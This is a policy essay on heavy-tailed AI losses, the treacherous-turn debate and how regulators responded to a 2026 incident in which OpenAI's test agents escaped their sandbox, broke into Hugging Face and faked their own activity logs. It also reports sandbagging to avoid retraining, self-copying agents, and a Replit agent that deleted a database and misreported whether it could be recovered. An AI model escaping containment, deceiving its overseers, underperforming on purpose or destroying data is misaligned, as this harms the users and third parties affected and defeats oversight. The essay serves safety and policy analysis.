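Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate the expected loss. The proof assumes that the underwriters' errors average zero. If underwriters consistently overestimate frightening scenarios, adding more of them makes the estimate of the total loss less accurate. Having different people write and underwrite the scenarios should reduce this bias, because the underwriters can give a vivid story a very low probability. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite. If the tail is very heavy, that average depends mostly on the cap.

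They admit that scenario writers will favour events that resemble ones they already know, and that nobody will think of some dangers. An AI system with harmful aims might choose an action because no scenario covered it, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private. The method is still better than assuming that unobserved losses are zero, because it gives people specific numbers to debate, and a scenario can show where to put a safeguard even if its estimated probability is badly wrong.

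### Why losses could be heavy-tailed

The best argument for a heavy tail is that many users depend on the same few systems. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI fault. If the faults are independent, about ten companies suffer a loss each year, and the chance that more than 30 do is less than one in ten million. If all 1,000 use one model and the fault is in that model, the average loss is still $10 million a year, but they lose nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century.

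AI failures seem more likely than failures in most industries to affect many users at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in a way that made it flatter users and sometimes reinforce their delusions. Everyone using that version got the change at the same time. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

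Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Across 71 models, pairs agreed about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question count as sharing an error.

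Forecasting gives similar results without that problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about real events. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4.

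This matters for safety because companies often use one AI system to check another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that layered defences rely on their parts failing under different conditions. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had been independent.

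All of these experiments measured wrong answers, and many systems can give the same wrong answer without causing a catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also gives reasons why a fault might not spread to everyone. Each provider runs several kinds of model, most application developers keep a second provider as a backup, and developers replace much of the software every few months.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. In December 2021 the developers of Log4j, a free tool that a vast number of programs use to record their activity, released emergency fixes for a flaw that let attackers take over a computer remotely. Within days attackers around the world were trying to exploit it. But the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw.

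The Log4j flaw showed how much can depend on one software component, even though attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. AI can make such flaws easier to find, which helps both attackers and defenders. If defenders fix a flaw before anyone does serious damage with it, a harm-triggered rule does not take effect.

Speed could produce a heavy tail even without a shared fault. Suppose an AI agent that spreads by copying itself does damage that doubles at regular intervals, and that in any given hour people have the same chance of stopping it. The final damage then follows a power law with

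α = doubling time / (0.69 × average time to stop it)

If the damage doubles every hour and people need an hour on average to stop it, α is about 1.4. If they need three hours, α is about 0.5. Most incidents would still end early, but the few that lasted all day would do most of the damage. α depends on how fast the damage grows relative to how fast people respond, so doubling both speeds leaves it unchanged. The danger comes when software spreads in minutes but the people who could stop it must meet before they can act. Real growth slows when an agent runs out of computers to copy itself to.

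AI is also entering fields whose losses already seem to have a heavy tail. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) combined 24 cyber catastrophes from the past 30 years with smaller events from insurance claims. They found that a power law with an α of 0.7 to 0.85 was plausible, so events ten times as large were five to seven times rarer. The small events fitted the same distribution as the catastrophes. Losses from AI-assisted attacks on the same targets would probably have a similar tail, unless AI changes how attacks spread.

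### Whether the worst failures would come without warning

A power law describes large failures that are bigger versions of small ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a possible catastrophe of a different kind, the "treacherous turn", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system with harmful aims might behave well while it is weak, because people would shut it down or retrain it if it didn't. It would stop cooperating once it was strong enough to succeed.

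If Bostrom is right, good behaviour is not evidence of safety, because a safe system and a dangerous one would pass the same tests. In Gans's model, each period without harm makes the regulator more confident, but if Bostrom is right, even a decade without harm would not justify extra confidence. Carpenter and colleagues make a similar point when they choose a model in which the rate of catastrophes stays the same however long people have waited. They think this suits a scheming system, which would not want to reveal when it was likely to act.

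The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks a system with bad values would more likely reveal them before it became good enough at deception to hide them, which he calls a "sordid stumble". On this view, faking good values is difficult because the system has to identify what people expect in every situation and never slip, so a weak system would try something clumsy and get caught.

Counting the systems that might reveal harmful aims before one could succeed can partly reconcile the two views. Suppose developers build five generations of AI with harmful aims before one could succeed, and each generation has a 30 percent chance of giving itself away. The chance of no warning at all is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. But later generations should be better at hiding. If the five chances are instead 30, 20, 10, 5 and 2 percent, the chance of no warning rises to 47 percent. It would be higher if the systems were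 so similar that they all hid their aims for the same reason.

The misbehaviour recorded in 2025 and 2026 mostly looks like stumbling. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database against instructions, then gave him false information about whether he could recover it. In 2026 agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Both systems misbehaved before they were powerful enough to get away with it, which is evidence against the strictest version of the treacherous turn, in which people see no misbehaviour until the end.

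An earlier experiment is harder to classify. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, found in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* that several models did worse on an arithmetic test, apparently on purpose, after reading that high scores would lead to retraining that removed the skill. The researchers designed the test to see whether this would happen, so the result doesn't show how common it is in ordinary use. They detected it by comparing these scores with the same models' scores when doing well had no such consequence. Without that comparison, the models would have just seemed poor at arithmetic.

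These cases are a biased sample because they include only misbehaviour that people noticed. They support Goertzel's prediction that there will be some warnings, but they don't show that warnings will remain common as systems improve, and the arithmetic experiment suggests that some may be hard to spot. A regulator would also have to count events in which nobody was hurt, since most warnings so far have been of that kind.

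### A cap that rises with capability

How much damage an AI system can do depends on its capabilities and what people let it control. A chatbot that only answers questions about refunds can cost its owner some money, but an agent with access to a bank's payment system can do far more damage, even if it makes mistakes less often.

If the worst possible AI failure becomes more costly over time, past records understate the danger most when the tail is heavy. Suppose a database includes only failures that cost at least $1 million, and the worst possible failure costs $1 billion. A few years later that maximum has risen to $1 trillion, but the number of failures and the tail exponent α, where smaller values mean a heavier tail, have stayed the same. At α = 0.5, the average loss rises from about $32 million to $1 billion, and about one failure in 33 exceeds the old maximum. At α = 1 the average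 only doubles, and at α = 2 it hardly changes.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the worst losses are rising. It starts with an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. A tribunal later ordered the airline to pay about C$800. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, blaming false claims in an AI search feature for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. By 2026 families were bringing a growing number of wrongful death cases. The trend is plausible, but these examples don't establish it. The property company Zillow wrote down about $300 million in 2021 on houses it had bought with the help of a pricing algorithm, so starting with Air Canada makes the rise look much steeper.

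Measured capabilities are better evidence of the maximum possible damage than past incidents are. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. No earlier record of AI incidents could have included an attack by such a system, because none existed. Anthropic initially restricted access to give defenders time to fix their software. This may have lowered that maximum somewhat, since defenders can use the same ability to find flaws and repair them.

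### Four kinds of failure

Using one tail exponent for all AI failures would group a chatbot's bad legal advice with an engineered pandemic. Product faults, misuse, systemic failures and loss of control have different causes and limits, so they need separate judgments.

Most product faults hurt one user at a time. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the examples of somebody taking a model's faulty advice and a model reproducing copyrighted text. There may be many victims, but they come to light gradually. A single self-driving car crash can kill only the people in or near the vehicles involved. Harm triggers suit these failures because they are frequent enough for regulators to learn from and companies can usually pay for the damage. Compulsory reporting like California's could eventually provide enough data to estimate α reliably for them.

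Misuse ranges from fraud to mass murder. For cyberattacks, the exponent that Henderson and colleagues found is a reasonable starting point, and small attacks often use the same weaknesses as large ones. The main difficulty is acting on what small attacks reveal. Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools, they found a jump in incidents in March 2022 that lasted until their data ended 43 months later. Nobody could recall deepfake software that thousands of people had copied, whereas Uber could stop its test cars within days of a death.

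A regulator would learn almost nothing about an engineered virus from a thousand cases of AI-assisted fraud, and the only certain cap on deaths from such a virus is the world's population. The first serious biological attack could itself be the catastrophe, so a harm trigger is a poor safeguard. Tests of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon are much more useful.

A systemic failure spreads through shared software or through systems that react to one another, as trading algorithms have done in sudden market crashes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, at an estimated cost to the United States of tens of billions of dollars. An AI coding agent could introduce a similar bug. Losses from systemic failures probably have a heavy tail up to a cap that depends on how many organisations use the shared software. *The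 Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that insuring against the failure of a shared model would cost more than customers would plausibly pay, because they would all claim at the same time.

Small outages share causes with large ones, so they should provide useful warnings. But a regulator can act without waiting for them, by finding out what proportion of hospitals or banks depend on one model and requiring backups when that proportion gets too high.

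Loss of control is the hardest to judge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, from December 2025, includes among its examples of catastrophic risk a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before people shut it down. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was similar enough to make the example look realistic, but it did little damage. Failures like that might become steadily larger, which would make the early ones precursors, or the worst failure might come from a system that had avoided every small one.

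Nobody has evidence that rules out the second possibility, and no number of minor incidents could provide it. A harm trigger is therefore least dependable for loss of control, which also has the highest cap on severity. Near misses and capability tests offer an earlier chance to act, but a system that was hiding its aims could do badly on the tests on purpose, as some models did in Apollo Research's arithmetic test.

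## How governments responded to the AI containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody was physically hurt. California and the European Union already had incident rules for AI developers, so the case was an early test of how those rules work when a developer loses control of its AI.

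### From the first signs to disclosure

OpenAI had evidence of the problem almost two months before understanding it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were accessing the internet without permission and that one was exchanging messages with others. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Their staff fixed the faults they had found, and the tests resumed.

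| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees unauthorised internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
| From 10 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 10 August | A California official says the event did not have to be reported |
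| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |
| 30 September | California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| October | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The public first heard of the attack from the victim, three days before OpenAI's own alert. If the agents had picked a company with weaker security, perhaps nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not monitoring these tests that way. It also accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs.

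OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" when it disclosed its role, and the following week it announced an outside review. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the signs in May and the week in which OpenAI finally found the problem. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The review provides useful evidence about the agents but little about the company's management.

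Similar failures came to light around the same time. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had disclosed a different escape the day before, in which an unreleased model posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In April, a researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and the model went further than asked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had accessed other organisations' computers without permission. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

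### Why California's threshold did not fire

California's law on the largest AI models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

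- tampering with a model's weights, or stealing or gaining access to them without permission, if this "results in death or bodily injury"
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens during a test meant to bring out such deception

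A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face attack caused no injuries, and nothing suggests the damage came close to $1 billion. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

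The clause on deception is the only one that could have applied. It has the law's only exclusion for evaluations, which covers just those meant to bring out deceptive behaviour. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that test measured how well models could hack. Mission Local reports that the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer, and nobody had designed the test to see whether they would. One can therefore reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the event, provided that it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI calls the event a "warning shot" for the possibility of losing control of its models.

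State officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold". The detailed reports came out 16 days later, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is sensible, but this incident was hardly routine. If a hacking test counts as a test for deception, the clause will also fail to cover many of the earliest warnings, because developers test models before they release them.

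The $1 billion threshold would miss most large attacks too. Suppose that AI attacks have the same tail as the cyber catastrophes that Henderson and colleagues studied, with an exponent α of 0.7 to 0.85. Among attacks that cost at least $10 million, the share that cost more than $1 billion would be

(10 million / 1 billion)^α = 2 to 4 percent

On that assumption, California would hear about only one in 25 to 50 such attacks, unless somebody was hurt or the deception clause applied.

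A report to the state might not have added much in July. A 15-day deadline starting on 20 July would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI made the incident public. The law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so the public might never have seen it. An earlier report would have been much more useful. If developers had 15 days to report unauthorised internet access during testing, California could have known by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. Kara's GovAI proposal for near-miss reporting would cover such cases, but it would help only if the staff who saw the first signs recognised them as reportable.

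SB 53 also imposes duties that do not depend on an incident. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months, and may not make materially false statements about that risk. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

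Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the earlier, vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of each developer's safety practices, whether or not anyone reported an accident. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI was not monitoring its most dangerous tests. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

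### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered some events without harm, such as a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for the incidents of summer 2026, and its shorter deadline does not help if its definition of an incident leaves out the event. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that people who work in national security plan their response before an attack.

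The European Union's AI Act came closer to working. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the harms that make an incident serious:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
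- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Unlike California's law, this definition has no minimum number of victims or minimum cost. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face event was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face event to the AI Office.

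A similar event could easily escape the definition, because the incident has to lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. If the agents had reached the internet and then stopped, or had broken into only OpenAI's own computers, the safety failure would have been much the same, but a serious harm would have been hard to identify. DLA Piper also notes that the Act leaves many terms vague or undefined, and a developer that doesn't want to report can exploit this. The European rule is therefore still mostly a harm trigger, though with a much lower threshold than California's.

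The Commission has made reporting a little easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a developer that reports may still be fined, so developers have much weaker protection than American pilots do.

### What governments did without any deaths

Governments acted after the incident, mostly without using a harm trigger. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

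Bonta relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to all kinds of companies and do not require a death. Xinhua reports that he wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations he is suing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each organisation, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

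OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has made an extensive and transparent effort to fix it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Until a court rules or the two sides settle, the lawsuit does not oblige OpenAI to change anything.

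A coalition of state attorneys general had already demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released" in July. But OpenAI says the model that did most of the damage was for internal research only and that it never planned to release it, so a law written to stop unsafe releases would not have applied.

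Federal action was weaker. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. The White House called for immediate disclosure, and in October the federal government set out voluntary practices. Developers may follow these practices to stay on good terms with the government, but they are not legally binding, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies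 as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far.

An investigation could end in a fine of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, but the Commission would first have to address the Act's exemption for research, because both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, while some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. If the lawyers are right, Europe can require companies to report some escapes but has very little power to punish the failures that caused them.

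OpenAI itself made the fastest changes. By 26 August it had put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It also required closer monitoring of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. After a severe alert, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures are substantial, but OpenAI can reverse them, as Anthropic reversed its promise to pause.

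### Did it work as a warning?

Some researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence have proposed eight conditions for a warning to lead to effective action. The table applies these conditions to the Hugging Face break-in.

| Condition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| The event happens | Yes |
| It leaves time to respond | Probably; security staff could still stop the agents |
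| It makes a strong impression | Weakly; most people's lives went on as before |
| It is sudden | Partly; the news came out over several months |
| It surprises people | Partly; security experts had predicted such attacks |
| People blame AI for it | Yes; OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible |
| It turns people against further AI development | Partly |
| A suitable response is ready | Partly; earlier bills existed, but nobody had agreed on a remedy |

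The break-in best met the requirement that harm be attributable, because OpenAI had records of its agents' actions and even their reasoning, and it published some of them. The developer would have no such records if an attacker ran a freely downloadable model on private computers. Investigators might also never prove that AI had helped someone start a pandemic, since they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from.

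The Hugging Face break-in did worst on attracting public attention. It was technically more alarming than the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but had little effect on anyone outside the industry. In the Colonial attack, criminals targeted the billing systems and never reached the pipeline's controls, but millions of people noticed because the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol.

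The backlash is harder to judge. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and Wiener, Bores and other legislators made a similar call. But companies can respond to an AI attack by using more AI for defence. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for this purpose, and Hugging Face used AI models in its investigation. This may well be good security practice, but it gives companies a reason to speed up the development that the letter's signatories want to slow.

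Whether the warning succeeded also depends on the goal. It achieved quite a lot for people who want better reporting and monitoring, but people who want a halt to superintelligence would say it failed, since no government has imposed one.

### A near miss that moved policy, or a law that failed

On an optimistic reading, a near miss prompted the kind of response that harm triggers usually produce only after a disaster. Nobody died, yet California sued just under four months after learning of the incident, and the Commission began questioning two developers. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be stronger. The warnings before Three Mile Island and the Paris air crash led to no comparable response until after the accidents.

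On the other reading, the law failed and the public was lucky. Hugging Face noticed the attack and chose to disclose it, and OpenAI then voluntarily admitted its role. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, people outside the company knew about no more than a third of them. Officials could act on this near miss because they learned of it through voluntary disclosures, which California's reporting rule did not prompt.

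Both readings are partly right, but the second matters more for the next incident. A developer that saw what happened to OpenAI might decide to disclose less. California's suit names only OpenAI, and a developer that kept quiet about its own escapes has so far avoided the same attention. Some of the facts in the complaint came from what OpenAI told investigators. Bonta may be right to sue, since the alternative is to let a company off because it confessed to part of the problem. But without a duty to report, his suit makes silence look safer. A duty to report near misses would reduce this problem, especially if the penalties for hiding an incident were much higher than those for causing one.

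If the length of tasks that agents can finish on their own kept doubling every four months, it roughly doubled in the four months between OpenAI's disclosure and California's lawsuit. One of the outside investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the event was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

### Why some campaigners don't count on warnings

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is a mistake to wait for warnings. They find it callous to hope for a disaster, but their main argument is that an event serves as a warning only to people who already know what it would mean. If an AI system controlling hospital equipment let thousands of intensive care patients die, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have made up their minds or lost interest,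 and the next such event would seem less shocking.

Experts can also disagree about a warning they predicted. Many AI safety researchers once expected that everyone would want to stop development if an AI system pretended to share its developers' aims. When researchers observed something like this in an experiment, experts argued about what the result meant, and development continued. The campaigners conclude that persuading people has to come first, and that the work is the same whether or not a warning arrives.

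Preparation seems necessary, and the Hugging Face case supports this. The people who reacted most strongly, such as Wiener and Bores, had been worried for years, while Lofgren and Khanna still thought they had been right to oppose SB 1047. Even after the developer confessed, officials and outsiders could disagree about whether one clause of SB 53 applied.

The claim that the work is the same either way is less convincing. If political change comes mostly in short bursts after shocking events, campaigners should keep finished bills ready and build relationships with officials who can use them. If it comes gradually, they might do better to spend that time persuading the public. Preparing people for an event may also make it less likely to change their minds, because it won't surprise them as much. The best-prepared legislator would probably know what an AI escape would mean and have a bill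 ready, but not expect to need it so soon.
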